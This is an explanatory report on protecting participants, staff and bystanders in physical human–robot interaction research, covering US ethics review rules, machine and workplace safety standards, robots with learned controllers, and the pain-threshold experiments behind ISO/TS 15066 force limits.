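# Protecting people in experiments with robots that learn

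## Who counts as a participant and which rules apply

In research on physical human–robot interaction, robots in universities, hospitals and companies hand people objects, feed them, support their legs as they walk and, in some experiments, press or strike them on purpose to find out how much contact hurts. Ethics committees, which must approve research on people before it starts, apply one set of rules to protect these people; engineers, medical regulators and workplace inspectors apply others. Most of these rules were developed for machines that behave the same way throughout a study. More research robots now run on software that learns from data, and researchers can change that software, or let it change itself, during a study.

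### The people in the room

In a hypothetical study at an American university, a robot arm on a table picks up cups and tools and hands them to volunteers who sit facing it. Software trained on recordings of earlier handovers sets how fast the arm reaches, where it stops and when the gripper lets go. A graduate student supervises with a stop button in her hand. During a session, a visitor to the building walks past, close enough for the arm to hit him.

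The volunteer is a participant, meaning a person who has agreed to take part in a study and about whom researchers collect data. The student is research staff, there to run the experiment. The visitor is a bystander, meaning a person who has not agreed to take part but whom a robot could harm during a test. A bad swing by the robot could bruise any of them, but the law would treat the injury quite differently depending on who was hurt.

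These roles depend on what the researchers do, and they can change. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a regulation of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines a "human subject" as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyses it, or about whom the investigator obtains or uses identifiable private information. If the team also measures how quickly the student reaches for the stop button and analyses the times, she meets the definition too. The visitor's status is less clear. If the robot's cameras film his face and the team keeps the footage, his status depends partly on whether he could reasonably expect that nobody was recording him there. If the arm merely hits him and nobody studies him, he is not a human subject.

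### Research ethics and the Common Rule

American research ethics is based on the Belmont Report, which a government commission published in 1979. NSF's *FAQ*, guidance from the National Science Foundation on research with people, sets out the report's three principles. Respect for persons means giving people adequate information and letting them decide whether to take part. Beneficence means keeping possible harms low and possible benefits high. Justice concerns who carries the burden of research. For example, a team should not recruit care-home residents for a risky handover study just because they are easy to find. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, is a parallel international text for doctors. It covers medical research, so it bears more on a trial of a walking robot for stroke patients than on a handover study with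 students. It has no enforcement body and takes effect through national laws, funders, journals and ethics committees.

The binding US regulation is the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), HHS and 15 other departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 and left it almost unchanged until a large revision in 2017, which institutions had to follow from January 2019. The revision dealt mainly with stored health data and tissue samples and was not prompted by robots.

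Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve a study before it begins. The committee needs at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns lie outside science, and someone with no tie to the institution. No member needs expertise in robotics, but the committee may invite outside experts, who do not vote. To approve the handover study, the committee must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the researchers will select subjects fairly and obtain consent. Where appropriate, the research plan must also provide for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe.

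A study can go through a lighter review if the committee judges that it poses minimal risk. Under the regulation, this means that the harm or discomfort researchers anticipate is no more probable, and no greater in magnitude, than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. NSF advises committees to consider probability and magnitude separately. A project can count as minimal risk even if a trivial harm is very likely, but a tiny chance of serious harm calls for careful examination. A robot arm can pose both kinds of risk. Its gripper may brush a volunteer's knuckles several times an hour, which hardly matters. The stop button is there in case the arm makes a fast, wrong movement towards the volunteer's face, which may never happen in a hundred sessions.

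Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part, given after the researchers have supplied the information that a reasonable person would want for the decision, in understandable language, with an opportunity to discuss it and with as little pressure as possible. HHS lists what that information must include. For the handover study it comes to:

- the purpose of the research, how long the volunteer's part will last, what will happen, and which procedures are experimental
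- the reasonably foreseeable risks and discomforts, and any benefits
- if the study involves more than minimal risk, whether compensation or medical treatment is available after an injury
- whom to contact about an injury or about a subject's rights
- the fact that the volunteer may refuse or stop at any time without penalty.

The form may not ask the volunteer to give up legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. "When appropriate", it must also warn that a procedure may carry risks nobody can yet foresee, and promise to pass on significant new findings that might affect the volunteer's willingness to continue. Both requirements matter more when the robot can learn. A committee can waive consent only if several conditions are met, including that the risk is minimal and that the research would be impracticable without the waiver. It is hard to see how a team could show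 impracticability when its volunteers are already sitting in front of the robot arm and can be asked for consent.

Researchers call any harm to a participant during a study an adverse event, whether or not the device caused it. A volunteer who faints before the robot arm has moved has had an adverse event. The definition is broad because a team that recorded only the harms it blamed on its own robot would be judging its own work. The Common Rule's definitions do not include the term. The rule requires prompt reporting of "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others" to the committee, institutional officials, the federal department concerned and the Office for Human Research Protections, the HHS office that oversees compliance.

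The Common Rule protects visitors mainly through the words "or others", which apply after a problem has occurred. The criteria for approving a study refer to risks to subjects, so a committee can find that a study meets all of them without considering who walks past the table. NSF reads the rule's purpose more broadly, as protecting anyone a research project could harm. But the agency was writing about people whom interviewees mention, and the remedy it has in mind is mostly confidentiality, which does little to protect a visitor from a moving robot arm.

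The rule also covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and only if that agency has adopted the rule. A company that tests its own robot with its own money can therefore fall outside it. In 2011, HHS listed this as a problem in a table of reforms it was considering, and proposed extending the rule to every study at any US institution that receives some federal money for research on people, but the current text does not include that extension. Geisinger, a hospital system, concluded in a summary of the 2018 version for its staff that the compliance promise an institution files with the government now applies only to federally conducted or supported research, and that other research is not subject to federal oversight under it. State laws can add protections, and an institution may hold all its studies to the same standard regardless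 of who funds them. A volunteer in a privately funded university study may therefore have the protection of a review committee, required by university policy, that a volunteer at a start-up lacks.

Whether the Common Rule applies depends on a project's purpose as well as its funding. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A firm that runs its robot arm in front of people only to find out whether the product is ready to ship could argue that it is not doing research under this definition.

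Enforcement starts with the committee, which can suspend or end its approval if a team departs from the agreed terms or if unexpected serious harm occurs. The funding agency and the Office for Human Research Protections are the next level of enforcement. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that the government dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, in July 2025 after only six months, just after she had arranged funding for a staff member to study provisions of the revised rule.

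### Machine, medical and workplace rules

Machine-safety standards also apply to the handover arm. These are technical documents, many of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), on how to design and install equipment so that it does not injure people. The central task is the risk assessment, a written list of a machine's hazards, their severity and likelihood, and the measures taken against each. For the handover arm, the hazards would include a finger caught between gripper and cup, a blow to the head, a dropped tool, and an unexpected restart after someone has pressed stop. The assessment covers anyone the machine can reach, regardless of consent, so a competent one includes the visitor as well as the volunteer and may well lead to a barrier or a line on the floor.

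A risk assessment is required when someone designs, installs or modifies the machine. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025, which covers, among other things, how hard a robot may touch a person. ISO has no inspectors, so a standard becomes binding when a law refers to it, a customer or insurer demands it, or a university safety office requires it before the robot is switched on. For a one-off research arm that nobody intends to sell, the safety office may be the only check.

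Medical-device law depends on a product's intended use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A robot arm that hands cups to students is not a medical device, but nearly the same arm may be one if it is tested as an aid for people who cannot lift their hands after a spinal injury. Its trial then comes under FDA rules that protect subjects, whoever funds it. If the funding is federal, the trial can also come under the rules for federally funded research. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to bring the two sets of rules into line as far as possible, and that the FDA proposed a regulation to do so in September 2022 but never finalised it. Researchers work from interim guidance.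 These rules matter most in trials of walking and feeding robots.

Workplace-safety law protects employees. In the United States the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it, and employers must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The law probably covers the student if the university pays her as a research assistant, but probably not if she is there for course credit. Federal OSHA has no authority over state and local government employers, so protection for staff at a public university depends on whether their state runs its own programme. An unpaid student may therefore spend more hours beside the arm than any volunteer, with no ethics committee weighing the risk to her and no inspector responsible for her. Her only protection is the risk assessment, which may not have been written.

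### Controllers that learn

All four sets of rules require somebody to judge what the robot will do. This is possible, at least in principle, when the robot runs a fixed program. An engineer writes the controller, the software that turns sensor readings into movement, as explicit steps, such as moving to a certain point at a certain speed and opening the gripper when the pull on the cup passes a certain force. A reviewer can read each step, question the numbers and test them.

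A learned controller is software that does the same job but is trained on data instead of written by hand. A large set of numbers, called parameters, determines its behaviour. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs match recorded examples or score highly on some measure of success. The engineers choose the data and the measure, but they do not write the rule for releasing a cup and usually cannot identify the parameters that contain it. They learn how the arm behaves by running it, and their tests cover only the situations they thought to try. A volunteer with a wide sleeve or a tremor may produce camera images unlike anything in the training data.

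An update is any change to a learned controller's parameters or to how it selects actions. For example, the team might retrain the software overnight on the day's handovers, or leave the parameters alone and have the software pick the fastest acceptable movement instead of the most typical one. Neither change is visible in the arm, the table or the consent form. The effects of retraining are also hard to confine because the same parameters serve many movements. New data meant to fix a slow release can change how the arm approaches a left-handed person. A frozen controller, which receives no updates, can still surprise people, but it runs the same software for every volunteer throughout the week.

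Foundation-model robots take this further. They run on a large general model trained on far more than the task at hand, often one that maps camera images and spoken or written instructions to movement. In the handover study, such a robot might therefore do much more than hand over cups, and what it does can depend on how somebody words a request.

Under the Common Rule, investigators must report proposed changes to a study promptly and wait for approval before making them, except to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. A single experienced reviewer can approve a "minor" change, but the regulation doesn't define "minor". The rule depends on researchers recognising when they have changed the study, and they may not realise that retraining a robot overnight may count. HHS also requires committees to have a procedure for deciding which projects need confirmation, from someone other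 than the investigators, that nothing material has changed since the last review. Such confirmation would suit studies of robots that learn, but a committee would have to choose to require it.

HHS now plans to loosen this part of the system. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities' *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists a rule on exemptions and committee oversight at the proposal stage. In October, Avi Blizovsky's Hebrew-language article *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research* (2026) reported that the rule would widen the exemptions for some low-risk research and allow more flexibility over negligible changes to a protocol. HHS has acknowledged that some studies would receive less oversight as a result. It has not published the full wording, so nobody can yet tell whether replacing a robot arm's parameter file, a small change on paper,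 would count as negligible. Which of these rules requires anyone to find out whether a robot's behaviour has changed after approval?

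## How ethics committees review robot studies

To tell whether a robot's behaviour has changed during a study, somebody must know how it behaved at the start. In *Practical and Methodological Challenges in Designing and Conducting Human-Robot Interaction Studies* (2005), Walters, Woods and colleagues described how they tried to establish this for two trials at the University of Hertfordshire in England. They reported that researchers at the time rarely wrote about such practical matters in detail.

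### The Hertfordshire trials

The robots were PeopleBots, human-sized machines sold for research on human–robot interaction. In one trial, groups of children played two short games with a robot. In the other, adults came one at a time to a conference room furnished as a living room, where a robot wandered about and fetched small items for them. Each adult session lasted 40 minutes to an hour, and questionnaires took up to half of that time.

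Walters and colleagues had to satisfy two sets of rules before anyone met a robot. British health and safety law required a risk assessment for work activities involving employees or the public, and the university required an ethics committee to approve any experiment on people. The committee judged a written description of the trial and could ask for changes or reject it. The researchers list four grounds on which a committee may object: privacy, the protection of children and vulnerable adults, emotional stress, and physical harm. On physical harm, they expected the committee to check that they had considered the risks, but they devised the safeguards themselves.

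The robot ran several programs at once, and collision avoidance always took priority over the task program. If the robot was about to hit something, it stopped or turned away, whatever the task program or a remote operator had commanded. It detected obstacles by sonar, which picked up people well but could miss low coffee tables, so the researchers put a box under the table where the participant sat for the sonar to detect.

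A hidden operator watched each session and could stop the robot over a wireless link. Researchers call it a Wizard of Oz study when a hidden person controls some or all of what a robot does. The robot also had a large red hardwired button, within reach of anyone close enough to be in danger, that cut the power to all its motors even if the control software had crashed. The lifting arm was coloured cardboard made to look solid. The researchers worried mainly that its finger might poke someone in the eye, so they kept the arm well below face height even at its highest. They never left a participant alone with the robot, and they avoided giving the children sweets as prizes in case any had allergies or diabetes.

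No participant collided with the robot. The team had to stop a robot only while developing the software, and then mostly to keep it from damaging itself. This is a good record, but a slow robot with a cardboard arm was unlikely to hurt anyone badly, so it is weak evidence about a fast metal arm. Walters and colleagues admit that the robot could do little if a person walked into it. They relied on people to avoid it, and had to tell some of the children to be gentler or slow down. The children mostly listened when the robot's speech synthesiser gave the warning.

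Some of the equipment worked less well than a committee would have expected from an application form. The operators in the adult trial watched the room through network cameras whose pictures arrived about half a second late. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time, before the operator has begun to react. The robot's own camera had no noticeable delay, but its view was restricted. The adults also held a small box with a slider for showing how comfortable they felt, and interference from the network cameras badly corrupted its radio signal. This fault appeared only when the team ran all its equipment at once. Walters and colleagues report no such trouble with the wireless stop, but the fault is a good reason to have a hardwired button as well.

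The researchers tested the robot's programs heavily in the physical settings of the trials because they thought that "knowing how the robot will respond in all physical circumstances is critical" to participants' safety. That standard is demanding even for a program written line by line. In October 2004 the same group ran games at London's Science Museum for up to 40 children at a time. The robot played without an operator, and testing took much longer because the team had to find timings and sensor settings that worked with everyone who tried them. Walters and colleagues also recommend pilot studies with a variety of people, since programmers easily make assumptions about how others will behave.

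A team using a learned controller cannot meet this standard because its only evidence comes from tests. The collision avoidance and the red button would still help, because neither depends on how the task program arrives at its commands. They form an independent safety layer, meaning hardware or simple software that can limit or stop the robot whatever the learned controller commands. But a handover arm has to come within reach of a person's hand, so a layer that stopped it near every person would make the study impossible. The layer would have to limit speed or force instead, and those limits are harder to choose than a rule against collisions.

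### Exempt, expedited or full review

In the United States, someone at the university must first decide whether a robot study is exempt or needs expedited or full review, which determines how many people review it. At California State University, Bakersfield, a single coordinator handles exempt studies, and two experienced committee members review expedited ones, usually within two or three weeks. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Levels of Review*, full review involves the whole committee, which meets monthly for this purpose.

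The exemption that comes closest to fitting robot studies is for "benign behavioral interventions", which was new in the revised Common Rule (Oregon State University, *Benign Behavioral Interventions*). It applies to adults who agree in advance and whose data consist of spoken or written answers or audiovisual recordings, subject to conditions on privacy. Berkeley Lab's *Exempt Review* (2021) defines these interventions as brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. They must also be unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and researchers must have no reason to think subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing.

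HHS (2017) published a ten-question test for applying the exemption, written by an advisory committee to the US health secretary. Universities do not have to follow the test. The handover study easily passes several of the questions because its volunteers are adults who agree to take part and each session fits within the limit of a few hours on a single day.

The advisory committee allows physical activity under the exemption only if it is minor, incidental to the behavioural study and adds no risk. Its examples are using a keyboard, doing a puzzle, and walking while listening to music. Taking a cup from a robot is a similarly small movement, but the robot's arm could hit the person in the face. None of the committee's nine worked examples involves a robot. Some universities read the exemption more strictly than the committee does. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)*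 advises against using it for any bodily tasks or exercise.

The team's measuring equipment could determine whether the study is exempt before anyone considers the arm. The advisory committee rules out sensors on the body, even a blood-pressure monitor or a fitness tracker, but it accepts cameras. The study may be exempt if the researchers film the handovers and give out a questionnaire, but not if the volunteers wear heart-rate bands. On a strict reading, a force sensor in the gripper that logs how hard each volunteer pulls on the cup would also disqualify it. These rules are clear, but they have almost nothing to do with injury, since a team could come closer to qualifying by removing the heart-rate bands while keeping a fast, heavy arm.

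The Hertfordshire adult trial might not have qualified for the exemption because its operators, who were there partly for safety, were hidden. The team kept them out of sight so that the participant and a supervisor would seem to be alone with the robot. Under the advisory committee's test, a study that deceives people can be exempt only if they agree beforehand to being misled or kept unaware. The children's games could not qualify at any level of risk, because the exemption covers only adults.

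A handover study that is not exempt may still qualify for expedited review if it poses minimal risk and fits one of the government's listed categories. Two categories in the University of the District of Columbia's *Review Process* suit such a study well. One covers video and other recordings made for research, and the other covers research on behaviour, including "human factors evaluation", the study of how well equipment suits the people who use it. Expedited review seems appropriate for an ordinary handover study with a light, slow arm. To decide whether the risk is minimal, though, reviewers also need to know the arm's top speed, its force limits and what happens when the software fails, because a researcher can select the right category without supplying these details.

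Suppose the team wants to learn how much contact people tolerate, and has the arm press on volunteers' forearms until they report pain. This study cannot be exempt, because an exempt intervention must be painless. It may still qualify for expedited review. CSUB's examples of expedited research include taking blood by finger stick, which hurts, so brief pain does not by itself put a study above minimal risk. The expedited category for behavioural research also includes studies of perception. A committee might accept a slow press if a mechanical stop limited how hard the arm could push.

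An ethics committee should be much more reluctant to classify a study as minimal risk if a robot arm strikes people at speed or if the force limit exists only in software. The likely harm in such a study might be a bruise, but a failure could break a bone. A study with more than minimal risk must go to full review, and I expect most experiments with deliberate impacts to fall into that category.

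### Campus rules for robots

Ethics committees have procedures for touching participants, but they wrote them with human investigators in mind. Caltech's *Physical Contact with Study Participants* (2025), for instance, deals with investigators who help someone onto a chair or attach a device to their body. Researchers have to go to the laboratory or the safety office for rules about robots.

The University of Illinois' *Robot Manipulator Safety Rules* require a faculty sponsor to complete a hazard assessment and obtain approval from the laboratory's operations committee before any experiment. If staff or human subjects will work close to a robot, the team needs a safety plan explaining how it will instruct them to avoid collisions, pinch points and other hazards. An emergency stop must be within reach whenever the robot has power, and a second person must be present when it moves autonomously.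 Anyone running new code must watch the robot with a hand on the stop, but the rules do not specify whether a retrained controller counts as new code.

Covering staff and participants in the same plan makes sense because the arm can hit either. But the plan goes to the laboratory manager, and the rules include no step for sending it to the ethics committee. The University of Illinois engineering college's broader guidance, *Robotics Safety*, last updated in May 2026, covers risk assessment, barriers and training but doesn't mention ethics review. UT Austin's *Robotic Safety* is for personnel who work with industrial robots and still refers to an American standard from 2012.

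A university's ethics committee could therefore approve the handover study knowing who the volunteers were and what they had agreed to, but without seeing the safety office's paperwork on how fast the arm moved. The safety office could likewise approve the study without seeing the committee's paperwork.

### What published papers disclose

Outsiders rarely see a committee's files, so they depend on what researchers publish. Kyriakidou, Padda and Parry (2017), in *Reporting Robot Ethics for Children-Robot Studies in Contemporary Peer Reviewed Papers*, examined 27 papers and found that 63% of the studies stated no ethical procedures. In eight studies, the children gave their own agreement to take part. Researchers told the children in only one study that people operate the robots.

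Papers about adults do not report much more about ethics. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (Rosén, Billing and colleagues, 2021) refers to a trend of underreporting, which Rosén and two of those colleagues had measured in 73 papers from three major outlets. They looked for mentions of ethics approval, informed consent, data protection, deception, and debriefing (explaining the study to participants afterwards). Informed consent appeared in 49% of the papers, and each of the other four appeared in fewer than a third.

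Cordero, Groechel and Matarić (2022), in *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI*, made a larger count, covering 236 studies from the field's main conference between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 114, or 48%, mentioned approval by an ethics board. The figure rose from 16 of 60 studies in 2019 to 57 of 103 in 2020, and was 41 of 73 in 2021. Cordero and colleagues accepted any statement of approval, with or without a reference number. Excluding online studies, the share was almost the same, at 80 of 163.

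The other studies may still have been reviewed. Conference papers are short, and authors may not mention approval because nobody asks them to. Some of the studies may have been exempt and so had no committee approval to report. Cordero and colleagues admit that they had not followed best practice in their own earlier papers either. Even when a paper reports approval, readers cannot tell from that whether the committee understood the robot. None of the three surveys counted injuries or emergency stops, so they cannot show whether reviewed studies were any safer.

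Conferences could require more of researchers. *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting* (Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 18 conferences that published human-robot interaction research in 2022. Only two had guidelines for promoting transparency and reproducibility.

### Codes, workshops and a draft standard

In 2014, the researchers Riek and Howard proposed principles for people who design, study or sell robots, in companies as well as universities, in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*. They argued that even thorough ethics review does not guarantee that researchers will be aware of everything relevant, and that most consumer robots in the United States reach the market with little or no ethical oversight. They also wanted protocols for robots that touch people, like those human carers already learn in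 training.

Riek and Howard's code requires kill switches as far as reasonable design allows, and requires that people can reconstruct a robot's decisions in a legal dispute. It calls predictable behaviour "desirable", whereas Walters and colleagues treated it as critical. A robot that learns can meet the weaker standard more easily, but people's safety then depends more on the kill switch. Riek and Howard hoped that professional associations would endorse the code, which has no means of enforcement of its own.

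A 2019 workshop focused on bodily injury. In *Dangerous HRI*, Robinette, Novitzky and colleagues defined its subject as situations where people interacting with robots, or bystanders, run some risk of bodily harm. They complained that the training ethics committees require often lags behind new research, and they wanted standards before robot experiments became "cautionary tales" in that training. They invited papers on how much risk is too much and on hidden dangers in experiments. Two years later, Rosén and colleagues chose five ethical issues for the field to discuss: robots that imitate emotion, the way researchers present robots, terminology, privacy, and Wizard of Oz methods. Bodily injury was not on their list, though they did not claim the list was complete.

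IEEE, a professional association for engineers that also publishes technical standards, is working on a more formal document, known as P3108. IEEE's official project page, *Recommended Practice for Design of Human Subjects Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, lists the project as active, with an authorisation dated November 2025. Bagchi (2026), the working group's chair, wrote in *Call for Reviewers* in May 2026 that she expected the document to run to 65–70 pages, with chapters on study design, handling participants, measurement, running a study and reporting it. She sought reviewers to find what the draft had missed, and planned to form a ballot group over the summer and submit the text to IEEE by the end of the year.

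P3108 is mainly meant to make studies reproducible, although the IEEE P3108 Working Group's *Subgroups* page also lists ethics and vulnerable participants among its aims. As a recommended practice, it would become compulsory only if a university, funder or conference required it.

The reporting form that Holthaus and colleagues tested comes from the same project. It is eleven pages long, and they suggest that conferences could build it into paper submission. They invited researchers behind 42 award-winning or nominated papers to try it, and nine took part. Seven agreed at least somewhat that a compulsory form would help reviewers, and two were neutral. Prize-winning researchers may find such a form easier to complete than most. The form has fields for ethics approval, consent, deception and debriefing, but its published outline lists none for injuries or emergency stops, so a team could apparently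 complete it without reporting that its robot had bruised a volunteer.

### Reviewers' technical knowledge

Better paperwork helps only if the people reading it can judge the technology. Scott, Bagade and Choudhary (2026), in *Immersive technologies and AI generate novel challenges to human subjects’ protections protocols*, explored this at a November 2024 workshop with about 100 research compliance officers, who help run ethics review at universities and other institutions. The officers split into ten groups, and each group spent an hour on one of three studies. One study put people in a virtual-reality horror scene while monitoring their pulse and breathing. Another used magnetic stimulation of the brain to create sensations of touch. The third tested whether software could identify people from their movements. The groups first discussed the ethics, then received technical details and assessed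 the risks and safeguards.

The brain-stimulation case is the closest to robot research, because computer science graduate students were operating a machine that acts directly on a participant's body. The officers judged that the study posed more than minimal risk, wanted medical professionals on the team, and thought that talking to participants was an inadequate way to monitor them. They disagreed about the main danger. One group gave priority to neurological safety, while another thought the stimulation carried little risk within established limits. Scott and colleagues compared the officers' judgments across the three cases with ratings by experts in privacy and user safety, and found that the officers overestimated some safety risks and overlooked some ways of reducing others.

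The study's evidence is at most suggestive. Every group received the technical details, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. The researchers analysed group notes with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a person then checked the results against the original answers. None of the cases was a study of human–robot interaction, so the officers' particular mistakes do not apply to robot arms.

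The difficulty of reviewing unfamiliar technology probably extends to robot studies. A committee that doesn't know robots can be too strict or too lenient. It might demand a barrier around a PeopleBot with a cardboard arm, then accept a robot with a fast metal arm because the application mentions a stop button. A learned controller makes review harder still, because the committee must also judge whether the team's tests resemble what volunteers will do.

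Some institutions already get technical help with other equipment. Researchers in Canada may have to complete the University of Waterloo's *Device Safety Review Form* (2018), which gives a committee the documents it needs to determine a device's risk. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the biomedical engineering department works with the ethics committee, reviewing study protocols and inspecting devices. A university could have an engineer examine the handover arm in the same way, as long as that engineer did not build it.

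## The experiments that measured how hard a robot may touch a person

An engineer examining the handover arm for an ethics committee can measure how hard it hits, but needs a limit to compare the result with. Since 2016 the usual source has been ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative applications, in which a person and a moving robot share a space by design. It lists force and pressure limits for 29 points on the body, which engineers convert into maximum robot speeds. Keeping a robot slow, light or soft enough to stay below such limits is called power and force limiting. The limits are based on the human body, so they apply equally to a robot with a learned controller.

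### Why the limits need volunteers

Researchers who test cadavers and animals usually apply loads heavy enough to cause severe or fatal injuries, and a cadaver cannot report pain. Before the 2010s, most experiments on living people had few participants or covered only a few parts of the body.

The first limits for collaborative robots came from the literature. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* how its research institute searched publications and databases for injury data. The insurers' early recommendations ruled out fractures, deep bleeding wounds and lasting damage to the skeleton, but still allowed a good deal of bruising. The insurers then paid for experiments on a stricter measure, the pain threshold, which is the lowest force or pressure that a person reports as painful.

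### Pressing and striking

In *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues report tests on 100 healthy adults at the university hospital in Mainz. The participants were aged 18 to 66 and included 57 men and 40 metalworkers. A machine pushed a square probe, about 1.4 centimetres wide with rounded edges, against 29 points on the body. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons a second (one newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams). As soon as the pressure became barely noticeable pain, the participant pressed a button and the probe withdrew. The machine tested each point three times, so each man had 87 presses, usually over two days. Women had 84 because the researchers did not test their chest muscle.

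The median pain threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger on the non-dominant hand. Thresholds ranged from 9 newtons at the 10th percentile to 26 at the 90th for the chewing muscle, and from 35 to 102 for the finger. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force on average, while age made little difference. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) confirms that the results contributed to ISO/TS 15066.

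The Mainz machine imitated a robot that slowly traps someone against a surface. A robot arm can also strike a person and bounce off, and the specification still relied on estimates for such impacts. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report on three studies that tested both kinds of contact between 2015 and 2019 at Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg. In total, 112 people took part, and the tests covered 28 points on the body.

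To test pinching, an operator turned a hand crank that pressed a probe into the skin. To test impacts, the operator swung a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kilograms into the participant, raising the speed in steps up to 1.25 metres per second until the participant said "stop". Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part in place. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The team used a hard probe like the one in Mainz and a foam-covered disc 3 centimetres across to represent a blunt robot surface.

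*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han and colleagues, 2024), a South Korean study, left the body free to move, as it often is in a real collision. The researchers struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh with a pendulum of about 13 kilograms. The speed started at 0.8 metres per second and could rise to 2, a limit they took from an earlier study of injuries to minipig skin. Pain began at lower forces with a metal wedge on the pendulum than with a rounded cylinder. The trial was not wholly independent of the German work, because one author came from Fraunhofer IFF. Two others worked for Safetics, a Korean company.

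### Protecting people whom researchers hurt on purpose

The Magdeburg studies are a good model for a committee judging an experiment of this kind. Before the first study, physicians wrote a report on how each test might injure someone, and the university's ethics committee assessed it together with the study plan. The physicians wanted the team to begin with the arms and legs, which withstand loads well. They considered it acceptable to test the more delicate parts only after those first tests showed that pain set in at forces well below the ones that cause severe injury. The committee approved the first study in April 2015 and an amendment for the last one in February 2019, so it could review the plan again as the risks changed.

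The researchers recruited participants through newspaper advertisements and notice boards. A scientist and a physician explained the study at a meeting, and people then had a week to sign up. Physicians examined everyone selected and could refuse clearance for a single body part, such as a kneecap, while letting the person take part in the other tests. Participants could decline to sign the consent form without giving a reason. At each session the supervisor asked participants how they felt, and after each test checked for swelling or bleeding under the skin.

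During pinching, the participant held a switch in its middle position to let the crank drive the probe, and pushed it further to make the probe recoil. With the pendulum, a participant could only refuse the next blow. Protection therefore depended on how much harder each blow was than the last. The team raised the pendulum's speed by 0.05 metres per second at a time on most of the body and by only 0.01 metres per second on the head.

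The physicians in Magdeburg ruled out the neck muscle altogether because nerves that control vital functions run close to it, and they feared that a participant might briefly lose consciousness and fall. The Mainz researchers had pressed on the same muscle, but they increased the force by only 2 newtons a second, as they did at the temple and the chewing muscle. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body*, the ethics commission in Mainz had approved the whole test design. Two German committees thus accepted different decisions about testing one of the riskiest sites, although the Mainz team only pressed on it and the Magdeburg physicians worried most about impacts. The Mainz team left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, and the female breast because of its sensitivity.

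Insurance covers injuries that these precautions fail to prevent. The German insurer HDI insured the Magdeburg participants against injury and had no claims to settle from 2015 to 2019. In Korea, the hospital's review board approved the impact trial only after the researchers had responded to its comments on insurance, recruitment advertising and the list of people to exclude. The Common Rule does not require American teams to compensate injured participants, even in studies that pose more than minimal risk.

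The recorded harm was slight. Muttray and colleagues counted 16 small bruises (haematomas) in 12,047 measurements, or about one in 750. Ten people, or one participant in ten, had at least one bruise, and a volunteer would want to see this per-person rate on a consent form. All the bruises were on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and none appeared before the second round of measurements, which suggests that repeated pressing on the same spot contributed. Han and colleagues found reddened skin in two cases and no bruises.

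The Magdeburg team reported no injuries, even slight ones, but this doesn't show that its procedure was safer. Only 11 of its volunteers went through the Mainz pinching test with the hard probe, and at the Mainz rate we would expect about one of them to be bruised.

### From thresholds to limits

ISO/TS 15066 sets its pain-based limits at the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds. At that level, three-quarters of participants had already reported pain, so the limits protect only the least sensitive quarter.

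Women can be hurt more often than this average suggests. The Magdeburg team found sex differences in pain thresholds at some sites, including the breastbone, thigh and kneecap, but not on the head or fingers. In its statistical model, the median pain threshold for a blunt press on the breastbone is about 37 newtons for women and 70 for men. The corresponding limit for a workforce that is 70% male is about 80 newtons, a force that would hurt roughly nine women in ten and six men in ten, according to the same model.

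Researchers also disagree about some of the measurements. Besides force, the studies measured peak pressure, which matters when a robot has a narrow edge. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) repeated the pinching tests at 15 sites on 90 Korean men, with a probe of the same size. The table gives the 75th percentile of peak pressure in each study, in newtons per square centimetre. ISO/TS 15066 adopted the values in the Mainz column.

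| Body site | Mainz, 100 people | Magdeburg, 11 people | South Korea, 90 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 124 |
| Back of the hand | 190 | 180 | 234 |
| Shin | 220 | 210 | 145 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 91 |
| Palm | 260 | 70 | 119 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 94 |

The two German studies agree fairly well where bone lies just under the skin. On softer parts of the body, the Mainz pressures are about three times as high or more, although the two studies measured much closer forces. Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz pressures are people's real pain thresholds, and they recommend their own values for future standards. Soft tissue spreads a load, so a very high peak pressure on the belly should come with a high total force, but the Mainz team did not find one.

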